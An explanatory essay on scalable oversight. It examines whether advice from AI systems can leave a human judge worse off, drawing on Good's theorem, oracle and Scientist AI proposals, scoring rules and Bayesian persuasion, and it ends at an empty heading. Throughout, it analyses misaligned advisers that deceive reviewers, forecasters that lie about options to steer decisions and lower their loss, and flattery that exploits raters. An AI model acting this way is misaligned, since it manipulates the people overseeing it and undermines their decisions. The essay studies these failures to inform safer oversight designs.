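# Human decisions made with AI advice in scalable oversight

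## What it means for a human to decide with AI advice

Scalable oversight is the study of methods by which a weaker supervisor can reliably evaluate or direct a more capable AI system. Many of these methods leave the decision to a human and give her one or more AI systems as advisers, which she may question, compare or disregard before deciding. A common safety argument holds that this design cannot do worse than the human alone, since she is free to ignore the advice. The argument rests on a theorem, but it also has premises that people rarely state.

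*LLM Wardens* (2026), a study of AI helpers that warn users about manipulation, reports that people struggle to keep pace with both the volume of AI output and the difficulty of the tasks. Supervisors therefore need help, and the problem is worst where the AI outperforms the person evaluating it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains that once raters can no longer judge an output, systems that learn from their feedback risk being rewarded for whatever looks good to the raters, including misleading claims and flattery. An AI assistant that gathers evidence or points out flaws is the obvious remedy.

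An *adviser* is an AI system that gives information, arguments or recommendations but does not make the decision. For example, the warden in *LLM Wardens* reads a conversation between a user and a possibly misaligned language model, and can advise the user but cannot block messages. The *judge* is whoever decides after receiving advice. This is usually a person, but some experiments use a weaker model as the judge, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes smaller models and ensembles of imperfect evaluators among the possible overseers. The *unaided decision* is what the judge would have chosen without advice.

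The safety argument is only that a human with AI advice does no worse than she would have done alone, so its baseline is her unaided decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a higher baseline, the better of the human and the AI working alone, which suits the question of whether teaming them up is worthwhile.

### Judgements that train and judgements that act

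A judge's verdict can be used in two different ways. Developers may use it as a *training signal*, which rewards or corrects an AI system while it learns. Or someone may act on it, for example by shipping code or giving a patient a drug.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent inside a company will not sabotage the company's research. In their scheme, a model that simulates human verdicts supplies the rewards, and training continues after deployment. They expect random errors in those verdicts to average out over training, but they worry about systematic errors, such as a bias that a clever system can learn to exploit. They also confine the agent to a "low-stakes" setting, where $\rho k$ is small relative to the total value at stake. Here $\rho$ bounds the loss from any single decision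 and $k$ is the delay before the next round of retraining. This condition is meant to ensure that a handful of bad actions cannot cause a disaster before training corrects them.

Errors in training labels can average out over many examples, but when someone acts directly on a verdict, a single error can be irreversible. However, a judge making a real decision can often ignore the advice and leave things as they are, by saying no or waiting. In training, if she cannot tell which of two answers is better and falls back on her own guess, the system is trained on the same weak judgement that made advisers necessary. If she abstains, the developer can drop the example, but then the system learns nothing from the questions that called for oversight.

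### The freedom-to-ignore argument and Good's theorem

Designers often prefer an arrangement in which the AI recommends and the human decides because, as Guo and colleagues note, the human retains control. The freedom-to-ignore argument turns this control into a guarantee. Write $a_0$ for the unaided decision, $s$ for the advice, $\pi(s)$ for what the judge does after hearing it, and $u$ for how well things turn out by her standards. Whatever the advice, $a_0$ is still available to her. She will depart from $a_0$ only for something better. Therefore

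$$E[u(\pi(s))] \ge E[u(a_0)],$$

and advice cannot leave her worse off.

The argument depends on its middle step. Because $a_0$ remains available, the judge can do at least as well with advice as without it by ignoring the advice. This does not show that the judge will ignore it, or will respond in some other way that is as good.

The best support for the middle step is a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in a three-page note in 1967. Free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility:

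$$E\big[\max_a E(u(a)\mid s)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a E(u(a)).$$

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now, and the left-hand side is the value of choosing after seeing the signal $s$. The agent could ignore the signal and take the act that is best without it, which would give exactly the right-hand side. Choosing the best act for each signal does at least as well.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, lays out the proof in discrete form, which is useful because it exposes the moving parts. Let $P(H_i)$ be the agent's probability for hypothesis $H_i$, let $P(E_k \mid H_i)$ be the probability of seeing evidence $E_k$ if that hypothesis is true, and let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ under it. Deciding after the evidence is worth

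$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

The value of deciding now is the same expression with $\sum_k$ and $\max_j$ swapped. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, so deciding now is never worth more than deciding after seeing the evidence. The two values are equal when one act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Others had versions of Good's argument before 1967. Torsell finds a closely related one in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage also had versions. The idea is now folklore among Bayesians, and Wheeler summarises this "lore" as "Cost-free information can only help you, never hurt you".

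*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves the inequality for buyers who can inspect information before deciding whether to buy it. It interprets the result for alignment as meaning that a Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself. This is a fair reading of the theorem, but it may not extend to AI advisers. A more informed version of the judge shares her goals, but an adviser may be *misaligned*, with goals that differ from those of the human it advises.

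### A plan to approve or reject

Suppose a reviewer has to approve or reject a plan that is safe with probability 0.7. Approving scores +1 if the plan is safe and −3 if it is unsafe, and rejecting scores 0 either way. On her own, she calculates that approving has an expected score of $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so she rejects and gets 0. The decision is close because she would approve if she thought the plan was more than 75% likely to be safe.

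Now give her an adviser.

| Situation | Plan is safe (0.7) | Plan is unsafe (0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser, so she rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, fully informed adviser; she follows it | +1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Adviser that always recommends "approve"; she follows it | +1 | −3 | −0.2 |
| Honest, fully informed adviser; she ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she follows the honest adviser, she approves exactly the safe plans and gets 0.7. If she always follows an adviser that always recommends approval, she gets −0.2, which is worse than the 0 she would get by deciding alone. If she ignores the honest adviser, she gets 0, the same as deciding alone, instead of 0.7.

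*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI explanations, defines the value of a signal as the gap between the score of a rational agent who uses it and the best score anyone could get while ignoring it. Here the honest adviser's signal is worth 0.7. The paper also treats the rational agent's score as an upper bound on the performance of any agent with the same signals. I think an upper bound is the most useful way to read Good's theorem when the judge is a real person.

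It caps the reviewer's possible gain from the honest adviser at 0.7, and any lower bound for her has to come from how she actually behaves.

### What the argument takes for granted

For the freedom to ignore advice to protect the judge, four things have to be true.

A guarantee that advice will not make the reviewer worse off is useful only if her unaided decisions are tolerable. In the example, she averages 0 without advice because she rejects when in doubt. A more optimistic reviewer, who believes that 80% of plans are safe when in fact 70% are, would approve everything and average −0.2, so the guarantee would only keep her from doing worse than −0.2. Scalable oversight starts from cases like hers, where unaided judgement is not good enough. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* describes a client who hires an expert whose work she cannot assess, and who may receive something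 that looks right but conceals its problems. The client can refuse the work, but she would be no better informed in refusing it than in accepting it.

*The judge knows how the adviser selects what to say.* Good's formula contains the term $P(E_k \mid H_i)$, the probability of the evidence given the truth. When the evidence is a recommendation, this term describes the adviser's behaviour. The honest adviser recommends approval with probability 1 if the plan is safe and 0 if it is not. The adviser that always recommends approval does so with probability 1 in both cases, so a reviewer who knows this learns nothing from the recommendation, rejects the plan, and gets 0. She loses 0.2 only if she mistakes this adviser for the honest one.

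A rational reviewer can make this mistake. Suppose she thinks the adviser is honest with probability $q$ and otherwise always recommends approval. By her own estimate, following it is worth $0.7 - 0.9(1-q)$ per plan, which is positive once $q$ exceeds 2/9. If she sees a one-in-four chance of honesty, she should follow the recommendation, but if the adviser always recommends approval, she will lose 0.2 per plan on average while expecting to gain. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because its expectations use the agent's own probabilities. Skyrms is careful on this point in *The Value of Knowledge*, writing that coherence requires you to *believe* in the value of knowledge.

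Testing an AI adviser against known facts gives a decision-maker only partial protection. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who does not know whether a medical AI is aligned, but knows that a heart procedure works better in patients under 40 and can check the AI's predictions against that fact. The check constrains the AI but is not enough to prevent harmful recommendations. The designer must still weigh the benefit of better advice from an aligned AI against the risk of being misled by a misaligned one.

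Taking advice can leave the reviewer worse off if other parties respond to the fact that she takes it. Good's theorem requires that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the relevant states, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that in games, where this condition can fail, extra information can lower expected utility. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if she predicts that you will look out of the window, or $2 in a white box if she predicts that you won't. The other box stays empty, and you think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you look, you become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, whose expected payoff, judged beforehand, is only $0.50. (This calculation assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts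 by what they bring about.) In the plan example, a system that writes the plans might submit worse ones once it knows that the reviewer trusts her adviser, and the 0.7 would no longer hold. The problem is harder if the adviser also chooses its words strategically.

*Hearing the advice does not impair her judgement.* Skyrms points out that the standard proof assumes an agent who is certain that she will update correctly on what she learns and then choose the best act. In his example of a failure, a captor is about to insert a "mindworm" that will make a prisoner update on the denial of whatever he observes, so the prisoner has good reason to avoid evidence. More ordinarily, a fluent and confident recommendation can make a judge less careful. Jain and colleagues report over-reliance among raters who saw an AI's verdicts and confidence. The judge is free to ignore advice, but she makes that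 choice after hearing it, when her judgement may already be impaired.

A defender of the lore can reply, as Wheeler also records, that supposed exceptions to the value of free information merely involve a hidden cost. For example, learning the villain's name before reading a crime novel isn't free if it spoils the book for you. This reply saves the theorem but does little for the safety argument. If persuasion counts as a cost of listening, anyone who claims that advice cannot hurt must first show that this cost is small.

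*Falling back does little harm.* Good assumed that the judge loses almost nothing by making the observation. The safety argument also needs her to lose little by refusing the advice when she has reason to refuse it. Suppose that each rejected plan now loses the reviewer's organisation 0.3 through missed deadlines. Approving everything blindly, at −0.2, is then better than her old fallback. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, repeat a distinction between an AI system that actively subverts human control and a passive loss of control. Passive loss can happen because people trust the system without good reason, or because its decisions become too complex or too numerous for anyone to oversee. In either case the judge may still be formally free to refuse. The fallback can also get worse with disuse, since Buhl and colleagues list among the risks of an AI that advises researchers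 that people may rely on it too much and perform worse as a result.

### Guarantees that need the human to listen

The opposite worry is that some designs' guarantees hold only if the human responds to advice in a prescribed way. She is free to ignore the advice, and the proofs of those guarantees don't cover that case.

One response is to restrict the expert's choices. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines systems that give an expert a short set of possible answers and require her to choose from it. This restriction can make the expert and the AI together more accurate than either alone. But an expert who would have found the right answer by herself will fail if the set leaves it out. Using human predictions from two earlier studies, the paper shows a trade-off between average accuracy and this kind of harm.

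Other guarantees leave the human free but make assumptions about her. In Overman and Bayati's model, an AI agent chooses at each step whether to act or to ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or to oversee. They prove that when the agent gains by acting more autonomously, the human does not lose. The proof requires that whenever either side changes its own policy, the change in its payoff equals the change in a single shared function, so it doesn't cover a human whose incentives don't meet this condition. It also needs an assumption about the burden of asking. For play to settle into a stable pattern, both sides must keep adjusting their behaviour to improve their own payoffs. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications that a designer has to build in, which seems right.

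In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Buhl and colleagues' sketch for debate assumes "good human input", which means the human judgements behind the rewards favour correct answers reliably enough. A judge is free to disregard the arguments and vote as she would have without them, but on hard questions this may violate that assumption.

The plan example has the same tension. The honest adviser is worth 0.7 only if the reviewer follows its advice. If she is free to ignore it, the design may be worth 0. If she must follow it, the design's value depends on whether the adviser is honest, and is −0.2 if the adviser always recommends approval.

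### Over-trust and under-trust

A person deciding with AI advice can go wrong in two ways. *Over-trust* is following wrong advice when they would have decided correctly alone, and *under-trust* is rejecting correct advice and deciding worse as a result.

These definitions are slightly narrower than the usual ones in experimental work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 papers and describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The difference matters for the safety argument because accepting bad advice does not take a judge below her baseline if she would have made the same mistake by herself. To detect over-trust in the narrower sense, an experimenter must measure the unaided decision, for example by asking for an answer before showing the advice. Of the 22 papers, 20 used a protocol with more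 than one step, which makes such a comparison possible. Twenty also tested novices, so the results are less informative about expert supervisors.

Counting individual mistakes can mislead, though. The reviewer who follows the adviser that always recommends approval over-trusts it on 3 plans in 10, and because each of those mistakes costs 3, she ends up behind. Change the loss from an unsafe plan to 1 and she still over-trusts it on 3 plans in 10, but now she averages +0.4, and following the adviser is the right policy. (On her own she would now approve every plan anyway, so by the narrower definition these errors stop being over-trust at all.)

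She accepts the same number of wrong recommendations in both versions, so a designer cannot tell from that number alone whether the advice is harming her.

Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance in terms of payoffs. They define a judge's reliance level as the probability that she takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own, and compare it with the level that a rational judge would choose. In the original example, the right level is 0 for the adviser that always recommends approval and 1 for the honest one. They split the judge's losses into those from relying on the AI too often or too rarely overall, and those from relying on it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. For example, a judge who correctly follows an adviser on half of their disagreements can still lose heavily if she picks the half in which the adviser is wrong. Telling her to trust the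 adviser more or less would not help, because she needs a way to recognise which recommendations are bad.

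## An AI that only answers questions, and the incentive to answer honestly

One long-standing proposal for making powerful AI safe is to build a system that answers people's questions but never acts, leaving them to decide what to do. Whether such a system has a reason to mislead people depends on what its developers reward. Some natural ways of rewarding accurate forecasts also reward lying, though supporters of the proposal usually assume that the system would have no reason to mislead anyone.

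### Tool AI and oracle AI

The best-known case for the proposal is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute, which worked on the dangers of superhuman AI, had neglected a safer alternative to AI agents. He called this alternative a "tool" and modelled it on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings, pick another route or close the page.

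In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well. Programmers can separate calculating from executing in nearly all modern software, so he expected them to be able to do so in more advanced systems too.

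Karnofsky pictures the human as a reader in full control. The tool may misinterpret her question and rank a bad option first, but he sees no reason to expect deliberate trickery from a program that isn't trying to get her to do anything. In a later comment, he described how she might work with a very powerful planner. She would print its plan using a fixed display routine, ask what effects the plan would have, and keep adjusting the program until the plan looked safe and desirable. She would then carry it out by other means. This depends heavily on her ability to tell a safe plan from one that only looks safe.

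In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and they assume that its goals may be flawed. A sufficiently intelligent oracle could then use its answers to manipulate the person who asked. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky objects that they describe an agent trapped in a box, whereas his tool has no goals to contain. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can build a superhuman planner without goals.

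Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the reader often can't check the AI's answers. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, is a search tree with billions of branches. If a planner outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, humans may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. After enough such answers, the designers will want to require understandable plans. But then the program has to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader, and it matters a great deal which effect it aims for.

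Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and it replies that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. An AI rewarded for the accuracy of the patient's beliefs could give this answer. One rewarded for good outcomes could instead give a false answer that leads him to do something beneficial, and one rewarded for his happiness would favour talking him into taking drugs.

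Karnofsky's picture fits Google Maps well, because a driver can look at the map and see whether the route is sensible. It fits the cancer protein badly, because the user can't check the AI's conclusion. She can only refuse the advice and decide as she would have without it, or defer to it and act on a conclusion she can't verify. Yudkowsky claims only that a planning oracle is far from obviously safe, not that it is a bad design. He also admits that he has made little progress in saying precisely what human approval of a plan achieves. This is a large gap, since human approval is most of the difference between a tool and an agent.

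### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop the most detailed current version of the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another answers questions by combining many theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's probability. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

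Unlike Karnofsky, they treat the human reader as a way for the system to affect the world, because its answers inform people who act. A system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable. Even a system that only tries to answer correctly can face a question with several correct answers. If publishing an election forecast shifts votes, for example, more than one forecast might come true once published, and the system's choice of forecast would in effect decide the result.

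Bengio and colleagues' main safeguard is to train the system on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from what happens after people hear its answers. They also want it to keep no memory between questions, and a second copy can check whether the first one's answer is safe to release. To rule out self-fulfilling forecasts, a user can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. But the user will read the answer, and the forecast may be wrong once she has. Bengio and colleagues also warn that some of the dangers of agents could return if users ask the system for plans of action.

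*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a formal argument about the component that makes predictions, called the Predictor. The Predictor learns from text that developers have relabelled so that what most sources say is recorded as "someone claimed X" rather than "X". This is meant to let it estimate whether X is true without learning to imitate the people who say X. The paper gives requirements for this relabelling but not a finished algorithm.

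The central requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training never selects a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. The Predictor may still forecast those effects. If developers later observe the effects, they may add them to a future training run's data as ordinary records, but may not use them to reward or choose the current Predictor.

A toy example shows what consequence invariance is meant to prevent. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward step makes itself true. A scheming forecaster could steer the number towards +5 by making an upward step more likely whenever the number is below 5 and less likely whenever it is above. But up and down are symmetric in this example, and a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them alike, so if it pushes the number up at +3, it must push it down equally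 at −3. Steering towards +5 requires an upward push at both, so this Predictor can't do it. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still steer towards 0, because doing so treats up and down alike.

Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with a guardrail in place. They sort possible Predictors into bands according to how well they score in training. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

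$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If one Predictor in a million were dangerous in the worst band, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a thousand. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones would be hard to measure because random initialisation almost never produces a competent Predictor to examine.

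The theorem is simple algebra once you grant that $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, as its authors acknowledge. The safety case therefore depends on their reasons for thinking that the product is small. They argue that serious harm would require many coordinated false assurances, that few Predictors would give these by chance, and that training has no signal favouring those few. This is plausible for harms that need a long deception. The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

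The guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. This assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, much as the freedom-to-ignore argument assumes that falling back on the unaided decision does little harm. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as only one part of a larger system for other reasons. In one example, software compares the Predictor's forecasts about a proposed patch with fixed safety limits before allowing the patch, and independent checks supplement those forecasts.

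### Scoring forecasts that guide a choice

The ban on feedback from deployment is needed because rewarding an adviser when its forecasts come true causes problems once someone uses those forecasts to make decisions. The ban does, however, prevent the adviser from learning from that experience.

Suppose a human must pick option A, which would succeed with probability 0.6, or option B, which would succeed with probability 0.1. The adviser knows these numbers and she doesn't. She asks for a forecast of each option's chance of success and takes the option with the higher forecast. The developers score the adviser with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. If the true probability is $p$ and the adviser reports $r$, its expected loss is

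$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(r-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $r=p$, so an adviser forecasting something that nobody will act on does best by telling the truth. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. The term $p(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable the event is and does not depend on what the adviser reports.

Once she acts on the forecasts, she sees only the outcome of the option she takes, so she can score only the forecast for that option. If the adviser is honest, she takes A, and the adviser's expected loss is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. If it reports A as 0.05 and B truthfully as 0.1, she takes B, and its expected loss falls to $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. She doesn't discover that the forecast for A was false, because she never tries A.

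Her chance of success has dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, so the advice leaves her worse off than tossing a coin, which would have given her a 0.35 chance. An audit of the adviser's record wouldn't reveal the problem, because the forecasts she acted on would come true about as often as predicted. Minimising its expected loss is enough to make the adviser behave like this, even if it has no goals for the world.

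Scientist AI avoids this incentive because developers don't score the forecasts that people act on. The drawback is that the system learns from those decisions only in a later training run, and even then the new records cover only the options people chose. Researchers in economics and computer science have looked for ways to keep the feedback while removing the incentive to lie.

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) studies a decision-maker who takes whichever option has the highest reported chance of success. Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric scoring rule gives the expert good incentives in this setting. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so forecasting a 90% chance of success and seeing success scores the same as forecasting a 10% chance and seeing failure. An honest expert therefore expects to score as well on an option that will almost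 certainly fail as on one that will almost certainly succeed. If the best option's outcome is uncertain, the expert may score better by steering the decision-maker towards an option that will almost certainly fail.

They also constructed an asymmetric rule that works better. It leads the expert to identify the best option and report its chance of success honestly, but the expert can report any forecasts for the other options that are below the best option's forecast.

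### Sometimes taking the worse-looking option

Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, worked out what it takes to get honest forecasts for every option. The decision-maker has to take each option with some positive probability, whatever the forecasts are. She also has to correct the scores for how likely she was to take each option. Let $\varphi(a)$ be the probability that she takes option $a$ after hearing the forecasts, and let $L(a)$ be the adviser's expected Brier loss on that option. When she takes $a$, she multiplies the adviser's loss by $1/\varphi(a)$. The adviser's overall expected loss is then

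$$\sum_a \varphi(a)\cdot\frac{1}{\varphi(a)}\,L(a)\;=\;\sum_a L(a).$$

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser can't lower its expected loss by influencing what she does. In the example, honest forecasts give an expected loss of $0.24+0.09=0.33$. The false forecast for A raises the first term to $0.6\times0.95^2+0.4\times0.05^2=0.5425$, and the total to $0.5425+0.09=0.6325$.

| Forecasts for A and B | Expected loss if she always takes the higher forecast | Expected loss if she may take either and corrects the score |
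|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 (honest) | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 (false about A) | 0.09 | 0.6325 |

In theory, any positive probability of taking the worse-looking option is enough. If she takes it 2% of the time, her chance of success with an honest adviser falls only from 0.60 to 0.59. But the correction then multiplies the adviser's loss on B by 50. If B happens to succeed, the adviser loses 40.5 on that one decision, about a hundred times its loss when she takes A and A fails. An AI system learning from such scores would need very many decisions before their average became reliable.

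Keeping her word is the bigger difficulty. Once she has the honest forecasts, she can see that A is better and has no reason to take B. But if she always takes the option that looks better, the adviser again gains by lying about A. She therefore has to bind herself in advance to taking B occasionally. Her freedom to choose as she sees fit undermines the adviser's honesty here, although it is a protection according to the freedom-to-ignore argument.

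In a simulation, a decision-maker can easily commit to giving every option some chance of being chosen, because the training code can pick at random and a failure does little harm. This is much harder when the options are treatments for a patient. If one of them might be a disaster, she must either give it some chance or take it off the list. To take it off the list, she must already know that it is too dangerous to try, and she may have wanted the adviser to tell her that.

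Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest a different kind of commitment. The system's answer is hidden from everyone on randomly selected occasions, and developers score the system only on those occasions. In the example, she would make her unaided decision whenever the answer is hidden. The adviser couldn't influence what she did on the scored occasions, so it would score best by being honest about any option that she might take unaided. It would still have no incentive to be honest about an option that she would never take unaided. She would also have to make some decisions without the available help.

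### Paying for a good recommendation

The decision-maker could also ask only for the best option and give up on getting honest forecasts for all of them. Chen and colleagues show that, for a broad class of preferences, she can reward a single expert in a way that gets the expert to name the option she would most prefer. She can then take that option without randomising.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) asks which rules reward both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast of how the recommended option will turn out. It finds that all such rules amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision-maker's project. A simple one pays the adviser 1 if the chosen option succeeds and, whether or not it succeeds, subtracts the forecast's Brier loss. With honest forecasts, recommending A earns $0.6-0.24=0.36$ on average and recommending B earns $0.1-0.09=0.01$,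 so the adviser now gains by recommending the better option.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, if the rule is to keep the expert's recommendation honest, the only other information it can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal is the expected value of following that recommendation. The human can't also get a reliable forecast of, say, the chance of a rare disaster that doesn't show up in the average. Their analysis assumes that she follows the recommendation, so the guarantee again covers a human who has given up some of her freedom to choose.

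Giving an AI adviser shares also gives it a stake in the outcome, which Bengio and colleagues set out to avoid. The adviser would profit from anything that raised the project's measured success, including tampering with the measurement. That risk may be reasonable with a human consultant whose powers are limited, but giving shares to a system much more capable than its supervisor brings back the dangers that led people to propose an AI that only answers questions.

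### Predictors in zero-sum competition

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Rubi Hudson, 2024) offers a way for the human to always take the option that looks best without giving the adviser a stake in the outcome. Two predictors each forecast the outcome of every option. Once the outcome of the chosen option is known, each predictor's reward is the other's loss minus its own, so the two rewards sum to zero.

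Suppose she picks the option with the highest forecast from either predictor. If both tell the earlier lie, reporting A as 0.05 and B as 0.1, she takes B and they tie. But either can do better by reporting A truthfully as 0.6. She then takes A, and the honest predictor has an expected loss of 0.24 against its rival's 0.5425, so it gains 0.3025. Steering her towards the more predictable option no longer helps, because that makes the rival's task easier too. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because a predictor that reports B as 0.9 gets B chosen and then loses to an honest rival by $0.8^2=0.64$ on average.

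Hudson proves that this competition removes the predictors' incentive to influence the choice, so the decision-maker can identify and take the option she most prefers. In experiments with a toy environment, training with the zero-sum reward improved both forecast accuracy and the decision-maker's results. It could also remove manipulative behaviour that predictors had already learned. This scheme requires less of the human than the others considered here, since she may choose whatever looks best to her.

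The argument works best when both predictors have the same information. Suppose instead that both estimate A's chance of success at 0.6, but one estimates B's at 0.3 while the other correctly estimates it at 0.5. If the better-informed predictor reports honestly, the human chooses A and the predictors tie. If it reports 0.61 for B, the human chooses B, and it outscores its rival by $0.2^2-0.11^2=0.0279$ on average. It gains by steering the human to the option on which its rival is most mistaken, which leaves the human with a 0.5 chance of success instead of 0.6.

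Othman and Sandholm had found the same weakness in decision markets, where traders revise a shared forecast and earn rewards for improving it. They proved that a trader can always benefit from exaggerating an inferior option's chance of success. Training two copies of the same model on the same data would make large differences in knowledge less likely, but the copies would also be likely to share mistakes, which competition between them can't expose.

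Zero-sum rewards also mean the predictors can't jointly gain by colluding over the score. This protection fails if they have goals of their own beyond the score. The competition also doesn't deal with forecasts that change an option's outcome. If staff work harder on A because they hear it has a 60% chance, A's true chance depends on the forecast, and the predictors may again have several correct answers to choose from.

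## A human facing one or several misaligned advisers

The predictors in Hudson's scheme compete only for a score. Many advisers would instead have a stake in the decision. For example, a coding model trained to get its changes merged gains whenever the reviewer approves. Economists have modelled such advisers for decades, usually under assumptions as favourable as possible to the freedom-to-ignore argument. The human knows what the adviser wants and how it chooses what to say, and she draws the right conclusions from what she hears. In these models, advice never leaves her worse off, but it often doesn't help her either.

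### An adviser that commits to a rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor wants convictions. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the results honestly. The investigation that gets him the most convictions returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. A "guilty" result then makes guilt exactly as likely as innocence, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, though she knows that only 30% are guilty. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

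Models of this kind, in which an informed party commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal and the other party knows the rule, go by the name of Bayesian persuasion. The reviewer who has to approve or reject plans fits the model well. Suppose her adviser knows which plans are safe and wants her to approve all of them. It recommends approval for every safe plan and for a fraction $x$ of the unsafe ones. When she hears "approve", the probability that the plan is safe is

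$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3x}.$$

She approves if this is at least 0.75, so the adviser can set $x$ as high as 7/9. It then wins approval for $0.7+0.3\times\tfrac{7}{9}=93.3\%$ of plans, and her expected payoff is $0.7-3\times0.3\times\tfrac{7}{9}=0$. (At exactly 75% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the adviser prefers. An adviser could make sure of it by choosing $x$ slightly below 7/9.)

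Alone, she would also have got 0, so the guarantee holds and the advice is worth nothing. But alone she approves no unsafe plans, while with this adviser she approves unsafe plans that make up 23.3% of all the plans she sees. The benefits of the safe plans offset the damage only if she has valued that damage correctly. If the damage from an unsafe plan is really 4 instead of 3, she loses 0.23 per plan by listening.

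Bayes's rule requires only that the human's beliefs after hearing the advice average out to her prior of 70%. The adviser gains nothing by raising her confidence above 75%, because she already approves at 75%. It also gains nothing by leaving her at 50% instead of 0%, because she rejects in both cases. So it brings her to 75% as often as it can, which is 93.3% of the time, and to 0% the rest of the time. This gives the required average, since $0.933\times0.75\approx0.7$. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern is common. The human is certain she is right when she takes the act the adviser likes least, but when she takes an act it prefers, she is usually indifferent between it and another act.

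An adviser that partly shares her concerns may be no better. Suppose it gains 1 from each approval but loses $c$ if the approved plan is unsafe. For any $c$ below 1, it still gains from every approval, so it uses the same rule and she still gets 0. Once $c$ exceeds 1, it has no reason to hide anything, and she gets 0.7. Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar jump for a lobbyist who can commission a study for a well-meaning politician. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the policy that is best for society and a fixed target of his own. He commissions a study that reveals everything if the weight on society's best policy is above one half, and no study if it is below, however extreme his own target is. They also find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce how much the adviser reveals, since a human who already leans the adviser's way needs less evidence.

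### What the reviewer can do about it

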